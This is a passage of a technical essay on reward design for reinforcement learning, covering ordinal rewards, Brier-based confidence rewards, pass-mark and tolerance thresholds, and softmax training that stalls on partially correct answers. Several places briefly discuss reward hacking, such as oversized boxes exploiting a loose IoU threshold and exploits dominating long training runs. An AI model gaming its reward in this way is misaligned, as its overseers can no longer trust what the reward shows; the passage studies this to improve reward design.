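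Suppose the reference path has six safe steps, three mildly dangerous ones and one dangerous one. A safe step is at least as good as all ten reference steps, a mildly dangerous step is at least as good as four of them, a dangerous step as one and a very dangerous step as none. The method is therefore equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If the reference path had no mildly dangerous steps, mildly dangerous and dangerous steps would earn the same reward, which the designer may not have intended.

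The method therefore uses numbers again, although they now have an interpretation. Weng also proves that numbers are hard to avoid. He considers rankings of runs that depend only on how often each grade occurs. If such a ranking is complete and consistent, ignores whatever two runs have in common, and lets any advantage outweigh any other when repeated often enough, it is equivalent to assigning a number to each grade and adding the numbers up. His 2011 paper illustrates the method with examples and reports no experiments. In the 2012 paper, Weng concedes that a reference point only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to choose it. He also shows that equally spaced rewards amount to using a reference in which every grade is equally common.

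Comparing policies directly removes the need for a reference but can lead to cycles. Suppose policy A gets the second-best of five grades 51% of the time and the worst grade otherwise. Policy B always gets the middle grade. Policy C gets the best grade 49% of the time and the second-worst otherwise. A beats B in 51% of comparisons, B beats C in 51%, and C beats A in 74%, so none of them beats both of the others.

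Weng also proposes ranking policies by a quantile of their grades, such as the median. The median grade does not depend on the spacing between grades, but ranking by it still implies a break-even probability of 0.5, because an ambitious policy has a better median than a safe mediocre one only if it succeeds more than half the time. A cautious designer could instead maximise the grade that a policy reaches at least 95% of the time, which raises the break-even probability to 0.95. With this method, the designer chooses a quantile instead of numbers, and the same attitude to risk applies to every pair of grades.

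Quantiles can also rank two plans differently depending on where the planning starts. Suppose that in some situation, plan A gives a high grade 52% of the time and a low one otherwise, while plan B gives a middle grade 62% of the time and a low one otherwise. A has the better median. But suppose the situation comes up in only half of the runs, and the other half end with a low grade 60% of the time and a middle grade 40% of the time. Seen from the start, the median is low under A and middle under B. A planner that maximises the median would choose B at the start, but would switch to A if it planned again on reaching the situation. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) tested a quantile method on random decision problems and on the control of a data centre.

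### What order-based learners achieve and lose

Joppen and Fürnkranz applied order-based comparison to Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations of a game. In a platform game, a character can jump over a deadly gap or stand still. Some simulated jumps end in death, which can pull the average reward for jumping below the steady, mediocre reward for standing still, so ordinary search often makes the character stand still. Their version chooses the move that more often leads to a better outcome than the alternatives.

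Joppen and Fürnkranz's search method, which uses only the order of outcomes, had the best average rank of five methods across 28 combinations of game and computing budget, at 1.6 against 2.5 for ordinary search. Ordinary search scored outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, with a third of the range each for losing, still playing and winning. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that a better scale would probably have improved its results, so the experiment doesn't show that using only the order is better than using well-chosen numbers.

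Their medical experiment shows what the order of outcomes alone can't express. One simulated treatment restored full health in 80% of patients and killed the rest, while a mild one always left wellbeing at 0.7 on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). A learner could also choose a much deadlier treatment or no treatment. Each learner treated 500 patients per run, and the figures are averages over 20 runs at the exploration setting that gave the first two learners their highest patient wellbeing.

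| Learner | Average wellbeing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.780 | 80 |
| Order only | 0.784 | 84 |
| Deaths first, then order | 0.699 | 5 |

The order-only learner preferred the dangerous treatment because it beats the mild one in 80% of comparisons. With only these two treatments, it would still have preferred the dangerous one at a death rate of 49%. The numerical learner also chose the dangerous treatment, because its 80% success rate is above the break-even probability of 0.7. Deaths fell only when Joppen and Fürnkranz made the learner compare treatments on deaths first and use the full order only among treatments that weren't significantly worse on deaths. This adds the information that the gap between death and everything else matters most, which the order of the outcomes doesn't contain.

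Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) applied the same comparison to Q-learning in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning normally estimates each action's total future reward. Their version estimates how often each grade will follow an action. It then chooses the action most likely to lead to a better grade than a randomly chosen alternative, counting a tie as half a win. They tested it on CartPole and Acrobot.

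In CartPole, the ordinal version reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than the numerical one. In Acrobot, the numerical version learned faster, but by the end of 10,000 episodes, both won about 30%. The neural-network versions performed comparably in both tasks after 1,000 episodes. The ordinal versions took up to two and a half times as long to compute.

Zap and colleagues also report a clear advantage for their method when they altered the numerical rewards to imitate poor design. They subtracted the smallest reward from each one and divided the result by 100, which keeps the relative gaps between grades. This tests how well the learning algorithm works with very small rewards, and with a constant shift when runs differ in length. It doesn't test what happens when a designer gives a mediocre outcome too much credit, which is the mistake ordinal rewards are supposed to prevent.

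They argue that reward hacking becomes easier to fix when only the order of outcomes counts, since a learner could then exploit a wrong order but not a wrong number. This seems too strong, because counting only which outcome is better sets the break-even probability between a safe and an ambitious action at 0.5, which may be as far from the intended goal as any badly chosen grade.

Two recent methods for language models use order in different ways. *GOPO* (2026) ranks the outputs in a group by reward and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 to −2, so five outputs get 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. This suits learned reward models, whose scale has little meaning. But a trivial difference between neighbouring outputs then counts as much as a large one, and the best of five failures gets an advantage of 2. (GRPO can likewise reinforce the least bad of several failures, as *CoRPO* (2025) points out.)

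*ODRPO* (2026) splits a grading scale into pass/fail questions, such as whether an answer reached at least the third grade. It computes a separate advantage for each question and weights it by the gap between that grade's value and the value of the grade below, so the objective still depends on how the designer spaced the grades.

### A case where the shape can be derived

For some tasks, the purpose of the reward determines much of its shape. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right and has to report a confidence *x* between 0 and 1. The outcome *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A natural graded reward is the linear score 1 − |*x* − *a*|, which falls steadily as the report gets further from the outcome. Another, based on the Brier score, squares the distance to give 1 − (*x* − *a*)². The table shows the expected reward for four possible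 reports.

| Reported confidence | Linear score | Brier-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear score, the best report is complete certainty, because the expected score, 0.3 + 0.4*x*, rises all the way to *x* = 1. The Brier-based score is highest on average when the forecaster reports their true belief, *p*. The expected squared distance is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)², and the forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero at *x* = *p*. Both scores give a higher value to a report closer to the outcome, so whether they reward honesty or exaggeration depends only on the shape of the curve.

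A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Several rules are proper, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. Requiring honest reports therefore rules out the linear score but leaves a choice among the proper rules.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train language models that state their confidence along with each answer. A plain pass/fail reward gives a wrong guess the same 0 as an admission of ignorance, which encourages confident guessing. Their reward is

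*R* = *a* − (*x* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1.

A model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0, even though this earns a perfect confidence score. If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is 0 for a deliberately wrong answer and grows with *p*, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

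The logarithmic score lacks this protection. It adds ln *x* to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − *x*) for a wrong one, so an answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.5, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more, since its reward is 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any proper score with bounded values can replace the Brier score, if the reward for correctness has enough weight.

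They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies paragraphs of text with each question. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

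| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

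The pass/fail model was a weak baseline because it hadn't been trained to state a confidence before the test. A stronger baseline adds a second model trained to predict whether the pass/fail model's answers are right. This second model had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, so most of the improvement there doesn't require changing the reward. On the other datasets, its error was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier term, which needs no second model.

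### Are exact degrees artificially precise?

Few grades have a derivation like this. For instance, nothing in the words "much greater than 1" makes Zadeh's degree of 0.2 for the number 10 right and 0.21 wrong. Philosophers who study vagueness object that theories with exact degrees of truth assign a sharp value to every case, even though the expressions they describe have no sharp boundaries. They usually call this problem artificial precision.

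A common reply is that the degrees are a model, and not every feature of a model has to correspond to something real. On a road map, a motorway is shown as a red line, but the red is only a convention. Similarly, it may be a fact that 100 is more clearly "much greater than 1" than 10 is, while the second decimal of either degree is an artefact of using numbers. On this view, a user of fuzzy logic should draw conclusions only from the features that represent something real.

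The reply works fairly well for logic that combines degrees with minima and maxima, because these operations depend only on which degree is larger. It works less well for rewards, because expected reward averages the degrees and training responds to that average, including any artefacts in it. Suppose a designer gives 0 to a program that doesn't compile and 1 to a correct one, and finds 0.35 and 0.45 equally reasonable for one that runs but fails its tests. An ambitious policy that produces a correct program 40% of the time, and otherwise one that doesn't compile, has an expected reward of 0.4. It therefore beats a safe policy that always produces a program that runs but fails its tests if the designer chooses 0.35, and loses to it if the designer chooses 0.45.

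A designer can limit the problem by treating the grade as a range. If anything from 0.3 to 0.5 seems reasonable, the ambitious policy is better when it succeeds more than 50% of the time and worse when it succeeds less than 30%. The exact grade matters only when the success rate is between 30% and 50%, and the designer then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

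## How the position of a cut-off changes behaviour

Many rewards sort outputs into grades, and the designer has to choose where each grade begins as well as how much reward it gives. Suppose the true quality of an output runs from 0 to 1. Policy A always produces outputs of quality 0.70, while Policy B produces 0.95 half the time and 0.40 the other half. The table shows their expected rewards under five rules. A pass mark gives a reward of 1 at or above the mark and 0 below it. A ramp gives 0 up to its lower end and 1 from its upper end, and the reward rises linearly in between.

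| Reward rule | Policy A | Policy B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw quality | 0.70 | 0.675 | A |
| Pass mark at 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Pass mark at 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Ramp from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.5 | A |
| Ramp from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.5 | B |

A earns more than B under any pass mark above 0.40 and up to 0.70, and B earns more under any mark above 0.70 and up to 0.95. If a ramp replaces the pass mark, its position still determines which earns more. When the whole ramp lies between 0.40 and 0.95, B earns 0.5, and A earns more than that only if the ramp's midpoint is below 0.70.

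*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) shows that a graded reward equals the expected result of a pass/fail test whose tolerance is drawn at random. The ramp from 0.5 to 0.8 is thus an average over all pass marks between those values. A passes two thirds of them, and B passes each of them half the time. Softening a boundary replaces one pass mark with a range, which the designer still has to choose. The softening does make the change from A to B gradual, since the two policies' rewards are nearly equal when the ramp's midpoint is close to 0.70.

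### Flat stretches between cut-offs

With the pass mark at 0.6, A earns 1 and would earn no more at a quality of 0.99. With it at 0.9, A earns 0 and would still earn 0 at 0.89. Under the ramp from 0.5 to 0.8, A's reward rises as its quality improves to 0.8, but not beyond. Adding grades shortens the ranges of quality over which the reward stays the same, but with cut-offs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an output at 0.61 still earns as much as one at 0.79.

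A flat stretch also lets quality fall. If the reward includes a bonus for short answers and the pass mark is 0.6, A can raise its reward by cutting useful content until its quality drops to 0.60.

### Settling just above a cut-off

Real outputs vary, so a policy whose quality averages exactly 0.60 fails a cut-off of 0.60 about half the time. If A's quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, A passes in 97.7% of attempts, and raising the average to 0.75 would add only 2.1 percentage points. The learning signal would also fade, because with eight outputs per group, 17% of groups contain a failure at an average of 0.70 but only 1% do at 0.75.

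If quality has a cost, there is a best place to stop. Let an average quality of *m* cost *m* units of reward, for instance through a length penalty. With a pass mark *t* and a standard deviation σ, the expected net reward is

Φ((*m* − *t*) / σ) − *m*,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best margin above the mark:

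*m* − *t* = σ √(−2 ln(σ√(2π))).

The best average quality is further above the pass mark when the policy is noisier. The margin is 0.05 for a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.10 for 0.05, and 0.17 for 0.10. With a pass mark of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best average is 0.70, which is where A sits. With a pass mark of 0.9, the penalty for effort would slightly exceed the reward even at an average quality of 1, so the best policy makes no effort.

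### Gambling below a cut-off

More scatter lowers the pass rate of a policy whose average is above the mark and raises it for one whose average is below. If the average stays at 0.70 and the standard deviation increases from 0.05 to 0.20, the pass rate at a mark of 0.6 falls from 97.7% to 69%, while at a mark of 0.9 it rises from almost zero to 16%. This is why B wins at 0.9. At that mark, a result of 0.70 earns the same as a complete failure, so the break-even probability is zero and a gamble with any chance of passing is better than a certain 0.70.

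If an output of quality 0.70 is useless, B is the better policy even though it gambles. But a learner can move towards B only if it already samples some outputs like B's successes.

### Overlap thresholds in images and video

Few controlled experiments vary only the position of a cut-off. Most of them report final accuracy, but not how outputs cluster around the cut-off or how much risk the policy takes, so they test the three effects only indirectly.

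*OPERA* reports the largest effect. Its reward counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. Segmentation quality, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 26.7 with a threshold of 0.3, 53.3 with 0.5 and 21.0 with 0.7. The base model scored 37.9 without this training, so both the loose and the strict threshold appear to have made it worse.

With the strict threshold, the training reward stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 of 4,000 steps. The format term had a weight of 0.2, so a model would earn this much for perfectly formatted answers with no accepted boxes. *OPERA* attributes the failure at the loose threshold of 0.3 to reward hacking, because that threshold accepts oversized boxes. A box that contains the whole object can have 3.3 times the object's area and still pass.

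That explanation is incomplete. The run with the loose threshold of 0.3 ended with a training reward of about 0.75, while the run at 0.5 reached 0.80. Any box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the policy trained at 0.5 would have earned at least 0.80 under the loose rule. The run at 0.3 therefore failed to maximise its own reward. Instability or chance may have contributed, since *OPERA* gives only one result per threshold.

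In *One RL to See Them All* (2025), Ma, Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to locate objects, using several reward thresholds. The reward was the IoU above the threshold and 0 below it. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly but its performance then declined, while with 0.99 it learned more steadily but much more slowly. The best schedule started at 0.85, rose to 0.95 after 10% of training and to 0.99 after another 15%. When the threshold started at 0.7 and stopped rising at 0.85, performance plateaued.

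They explain the decline at 0.5 by saying that several coarse boxes earned similar rewards, and their example images show boxes drifting around the target late in training. But this reward keeps rising with IoU above the threshold, so a box with an IoU of 0.9 earns 0.9 and one with 0.6 earns 0.6. GRPO can magnify even small differences in reward, so the flat-stretch effect doesn't fully account for the decline.

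Ma and colleagues also tried setting the threshold automatically, raising it when the share of successful boxes in a batch exceeded a target and lowering it otherwise. With a target of 90%, the threshold stalled around 0.85. With targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable. They conclude that the automatic rule only replaced the problem of choosing a threshold with the problem of choosing a target.

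The position of a threshold matters less when other rewards provide most of the training signal. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) compared IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 in a secondary reward that checks whether a model's reasoning and its box agree. After 400 steps, the shares of accurate boxes were 67.6% and 67.4%, respectively, on one test set, and 62.4% and 62.2% on another. *Think Before You Locate* combined a threshold-aware reward with a more even mix of tasks. Average IoU rose by 0.36 points out of 100, but the uncertainty interval included zero, and the gain disappeared when the prompt format changed.

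### Tolerance bands for numerical answers

Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to predict how many minutes a disruption to New York public transport would last. With an error of *e* minutes and a tolerance of δ, the graded reward was

*R* = 1 − (*e*/δ)^α if *e* < δ, and 0 otherwise.

With α = 2, the reward falls slowly near the correct answer and steeply near the edge of the band. With α = 0.5, it falls most steeply near the correct answer. The table shows results for six runs with Llama-3.1-8B, calculated from the relative changes that Fang and colleagues report.

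| α | Tolerance | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 min | 47.1% | 60.1% | 39.9 min |
| 2 | 30 min | 41.8% | 62.2% | 38.7 min |
| 1 | 10 min | 45.4% | 63.1% | 38.3 min |
| 1 | 30 min | 41.6% | 63.1% | 38.2 min |
| 0.5 | 10 min | 43.6% | 62.0% | 36.2 min |
| 0.5 | 60 min | 43.4% | 61.4% | 36.2 min |

At α = 2, the narrow band produced more very close predictions but a larger average error. This result comes closest to showing gambling. With a 10-minute band, a prediction that misses by 15 minutes gets the same reward as one that misses by three hours, so the reward doesn't encourage hedging against a long delay. Half of the disruptions lasted 13 minutes or less, but the average was 43 minutes because a few were very long.

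The effect is not robust, though. At α = 1 the average error hardly changed, and at α = 0.5 a sixfold change in tolerance made almost no difference. Fang and colleagues also chose the run in the first row for comparison because it had the most predictions within 5 minutes, which probably exaggerates its lead. Part of the insensitivity may come from the training method, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so the two tolerances give identical advantages when all guesses in a group fall inside both bands.

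A pass/fail band did worse than a ramp of the same width. In runs with Qwen2.5-7B and a tolerance of 30 minutes, switching from the ramp (α = 1) to pass/fail lowered the share of predictions within 5 minutes from 43.1% to 38.5%. It also lowered the share within 30 minutes from 80.7% to 77.2%, even though the pass/fail reward was given for every prediction in that range. The lack of incentive to improve predictions already inside the band can't explain this second drop, so the pass/fail signal was probably also harder to learn from.

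*MedCalc-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports learning curves for medical calculations under different tolerances. A strict tolerance slowed learning, and a very loose one made the curve swing widely. The paper's own reward jumps at a clinical tolerance limit and adds a bonus of exp(−|error|/τ), where τ sets how quickly the bonus fades as the error grows. Smaller errors therefore earn more even within the tolerance, and the jump is kept at the limit for clinical safety.

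### Limits on length and tool use

The closest evidence for a safety margin comes from *PixelThink* (2025). Its reward subtracts a penalty that grows as a model's reasoning runs further past a token budget. The trained model often stopped well short of the budget, as expected of a policy whose output length varies. But the task may not have required longer reasoning, and *PixelThink* doesn't report whether the margin grew with the variation in length.

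A looser limit can also make a model less efficient. *V-Retrver* (2026) trains a model to search for images and text, using a reward that allows a set number of tool calls without penalty. Allowing none reduced accuracy. Raising the allowance from one to two, or adjusting it to the difficulty of the search, improved accuracy by at most 0.3% but increased the number of calls by 28% to 46%.

Raising a token limit doesn't always make output much longer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) compared token budgets of 5,120 and 6,144 in training. The second budget was 20% larger, but token use per problem rose by only 0.3% on the MATH-500 benchmark and 5% on a set of olympiad problems. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.8% on MATH-500 and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the olympiad problems.

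### The number of levels

Adding reward levels shortens the flat stretches between cut-offs, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to locate items on a computer screen, using rewards with 2, 4, 6 or 8 possible values between −1 and 1. Average scores on three benchmarks were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8 respectively, so the pass/fail reward did about as well as the finer scales.

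*CoRPO* tested a coarser scale for rating answers, replacing ratings from 0 to 10 with the four values −2, −1, 1 and 2. This raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56 on tasks like those in training. The share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The four-point scale has a wider gap between −1 and 1 than between its other neighbouring values, so the experiment changed the spacing of the grades as well as their number.

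*R3S* (2026) found a small advantage for pass/fail when rewarding translations of mathematics problems. It tests a translation by checking whether a model can still solve the problem. Rewarding a translation if the model produced any correct solution led to an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 46.8% for a graded reward based on how often the model succeeded. The paper suggests that pass/fail works better when the number of checks is limited.

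Other comparisons favour finer rewards. In *V-Retrver*, replacing a graded score for the ranking of search results with a pass/fail score lowered performance by 2.4%, more than removing any other part of the reward. *ToolRL* (2025) merged separate checks on a model's tool calls into coarser ones and generally got worse final performance. Training rewards were also lower with the coarser checks, but this is weak evidence because merging checks can lower the reward for the same behaviour.

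*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared human rating scales of five, three and two points. Training on ratings from these scales lowered a toxicity score by 0.242, 0.225 and 0.198 respectively. The paper used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers collected in advance, so the result may not carry over to a policy that learns from its own outputs.

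Whether additional levels help probably depends on whether they carry reliable information. A ranking can be scored exactly, but a judge may not consistently tell a 6 from a 7, and GRPO can turn that error into a large advantage. This remains a conjecture because none of these experiments varied only the number of levels while keeping the quality of the measurement fixed.

### Pupils near a proficiency mark

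Schools provide clearer evidence that a cut-off directs effort. Under the American No Child Left Behind Act, schools were judged largely by how many pupils reached a proficiency mark. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied its introduction in Chicago in 2002 and a similar local reform in 1996. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The mark was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers shifted attention to pupils near the current mark. In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach cite a press report that teachers were told to "cross off the kids who would never pass".

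Pass/fail training can produce a similar pattern in a reinforcement learner, although the learner doesn't plan it. Prompts on which every output passes or every output fails contribute nothing, so the updates come from prompts near the mark, and moving the mark changes which prompts those are. The comparison is imperfect because an hour a teacher spends with one pupil is unavailable to the others, whereas an update on one prompt changes shared parameters and may improve answers to many. The study also measured where effort went, so it provides little evidence for claims about safety margins or gambling.

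### Testing sensitivity to a boundary

A designer can check part of this cheaply, without training a new model.

1. Save the underlying measurement for each output, such as its IoU or its error in minutes, along with its grade. Include outputs from several policies, and make sure some are cautious and some take risks.
2. Move each boundary separately across the range that seems defensible, and rescore the saved outputs.
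3. Check whether the ranking of the policies changes, and whether the difference is larger than the sampling error. Within groups, count how many advantages change sign and how many groups lose all variation.
4. Where the ranking changes, retrain with the boundary at both ends of the range, using several random seeds. Compare the resulting policies on a measure that uses none of the disputed boundaries.

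If a designer considers any pass mark from 0.65 to 0.75 reasonable, which of A and B ranks higher depends on the mark they choose, because the order reverses at 0.70. If the range were 0.50 to 0.65, A would rank higher throughout.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used the rescoring step to study a length penalty. It kept the saved outputs and their groups fixed, and replaced detailed quality scores with four pass/fail versions. The penalty reversed the sign of 18.56% of advantages under detailed scores from a rubric-based judge, compared with 0.15% under pass/fail scores. Because rescoring fixed outputs doesn't reproduce training, the paper then changed the training itself to test whether these reversals mattered.

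Rescoring saved answers can also miss outputs that the old limit prevented. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) cut saved answers from three models at 32,768 tokens, half the original limit, which lost 2, 5 and 0 correct answers respectively. This test can't show how many more correct answers a higher limit would have allowed.

A stable ranking is therefore only partly reassuring. In the *OPERA* experiment, the boxes from the run at 0.5 would have scored at least as well under a threshold of 0.3, so rescoring them would not have shown that training at 0.3 would end so badly. If a boundary matters a great deal, retraining at least once with a shifted boundary is worthwhile even when the ranking holds.

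## Why a learner can stop at half-right answers

In the *OPERA* experiment, the policy trained with the loosest threshold ended with less reward than it could have earned under its own rule. A policy can fall short like this even if the grades and cut-offs are exactly what the designer wants and a fully correct answer earns the most. The break-even formula can't be used to detect this problem because it compares only finished policies and doesn't account for how training produces them.

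### Growth depends on probability as well as reward

Shang and colleagues study softmax policies, which give every output a score and turn the scores into probabilities:

π(*y*) = exp(score of *y*) / (sum of exp(score) over all outputs).

Language models choose each word fragment with the same formula. If an update for one output leaves the scores of the others alone, policy-gradient training changes an output's score at the rate

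probability × advantage.

The probability appears because an output contributes to training only as often as the policy produces it. Suppose a prompt has one perfect output, one mediocre output and many bad ones.

| Output | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth rate of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.001 | 1.638 | 0.0016 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.438 | 0.2876 |
| Bad (all together) | −1 | 0.799 | −0.362 | negative |

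The expected reward is −0.638. The perfect output has the larger advantage, but the mediocre one is 200 times as probable, so its score initially grows about 175 times as fast.

Lowering the mediocre grade does little about this. With a grade of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the mediocre output's score still grows about 100 times as fast, because the ratio depends mostly on the probabilities. The mediocre output stops gaining probability only if its reward is below the policy's average, which here means a grade below −0.997, or practically no credit.

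### Why escape takes so long

An output's probability can fall even as its score rises, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose there are so many bad outputs that each has a tiny probability and its score hardly changes. The perfect output's score also hardly changes at first, so as the mediocre output becomes more likely, the probabilities of the perfect and bad outputs shrink by about the same factor. By the time the mediocre output's probability reaches 0.99, the perfect output's has fallen from 0.001 to about 0.0000125.

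The perfect output's advantage has fallen too, from 1.64 to 0.22, because the policy's average reward is now close to 0.8. The output's score therefore grows about 600 times more slowly than at the start. The mediocre output still has a small positive advantage. That advantage turns negative only when the perfect output is more than nine times as common as all the bad ones together, because a bad output earns 1.8 less than the mediocre one and the perfect output earns only 0.2 more. At the start, the bad outputs were about 800 times as common as the perfect one.

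These figures assume exact gradients. With groups of 16 sampled outputs, 85% of groups would by then contain only the mediocre output and produce no update. The perfect output would appear in about one group in 5,000. GRPO would strongly raise its probability despite the small gap of 0.2, but only after the policy sampled it.

Researchers had seen the effect in small examples before. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies on a three-action problem. When the starting probabilities were 0.05 for the best action, 0.01 for the second-best and 0.94 for the worst, training came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, training stayed near the second-best action for more than 7,000 iterations. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a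 chain of states, in most of which even the best action's score keeps falling during an early phase of training.

### What the theorem covers

Shang and colleagues compare two rewards that differ only in the grade for a mediocre output. One gives the output its true value, and the other gives it the same low grade as a bad output. They prove that if the perfect output starts out rare enough, training with the true values takes longer to reach a nearly perfect result, and that making the perfect output rarer can make this delay arbitrarily long. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients with very small steps, and outputs that share no features, so that an update for one doesn't change the scores of the others.

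If *p* is the starting probability of the perfect output, the time needed is at least proportional to *p*^(−14/13) when the mediocre output gets credit, and at most proportional to 1/*p* when it gets none. Making the perfect output 1,000 times rarer multiplies the lower bound with credit by about 1,700 and the upper bound without credit by 1,000. The gap between the bounds therefore grows slowly as *p* shrinks, but the actual delay with credit may be much longer than its lower bound.

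The theorem's conditions are narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the perfect output with a probability below about one in a million. The policy must therefore start out producing the mediocre output at least 92% of the time, so the theorem does not cover the worked example above. In the cases it does cover, a designer couldn't simply switch to a binary reward, because the policy would almost never produce the perfect output.

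Simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases covered by the proof. Shang and colleagues used the same three rewards with five outputs. The mediocre output started with a probability of 50%, and the perfect one with 5%, 10% or 15%. When the mediocre output had a reward of 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stagnated. The stagnation lasted longer when the perfect output started with a lower probability. When the mediocre output had a reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the perfect output. Training on sampled outputs instead of exact gradients gave similar results.

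The slow reward varies more at the start. In the worked example, its variance is 0.52 with credit for the mediocre output, compared with 0.004 without it. Partial credit therefore works as intended early on. The variation disappears later, once the policy produces almost only the mediocre output, so a count of wasted groups in the first few steps would not reveal this loss.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

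If grading a mediocre output lower than it deserves can speed up learning, then an incorrect reward can train a learner better than the correct one. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by how they affect the true reward during training.

| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output earns more than the perfect one | Harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output earns a middling reward and is more probable than the perfect one | Harmful, because training can stall there |
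| An output earns the wrong reward, but less than the policy's average at the start | Usually benign, unless it is really the best output |
| An output that the policy hardly ever produces earns the wrong reward | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre output earns a low reward and is more probable than the perfect one | Beneficial, because the policy doesn't stall there |

Reward errors on rare outputs are proven benign only for a limited time, because the proof fixes the length of training in advance and the maximum output probability it allows shrinks exponentially with that length. An exploit that earns full reward may be harmless in a short run but still come to dominate the learner's outputs in a long one.

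A reward of 0.8 for half a solution is a harmful error if half a solution has no value, but it is correct if half a solution is worth 0.8. In the second case, a reward of −1 would be an error that helps. For a given reward, training proceeds identically whatever the output is worth. The comparison of policies by Skalse and colleagues doesn't capture any of this, since a proxy that ranks all policies correctly can still be slow to learn from.

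Shang and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to choose a reward model. Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better answer higher. They modified this measure to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training would make that answer less likely anyway. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The modified accuracy usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

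The effect of training with a reward model can depend heavily on the starting policy. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of comparisons correctly. Training with it raised the true reward of OLMo-2-1B more than training with any of the other 12 reward models did, but it drastically lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B. A reward model with only 77.8% accuracy improved the same Llama model. The five categories evidently leave out much of what matters in real training.

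### Two constraints at once

Partial credit for instruction following allows a more direct test. Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts, added the same two formal constraints to each, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The graded reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met. The binary reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 1,000 steps, each with 16 prompts and 96 outputs per prompt.

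In one pair of requirements, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Many ordinary answers start with a verb, but almost none follow the alphabet. In another pair, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line.

When one constraint started noticeably more probable than the other, the policy could learn only the easier constraint with the graded reward, but could learn both with the binary reward. When the two started at similar probabilities, both rewards tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B showed the same pattern with other pairs of constraints.

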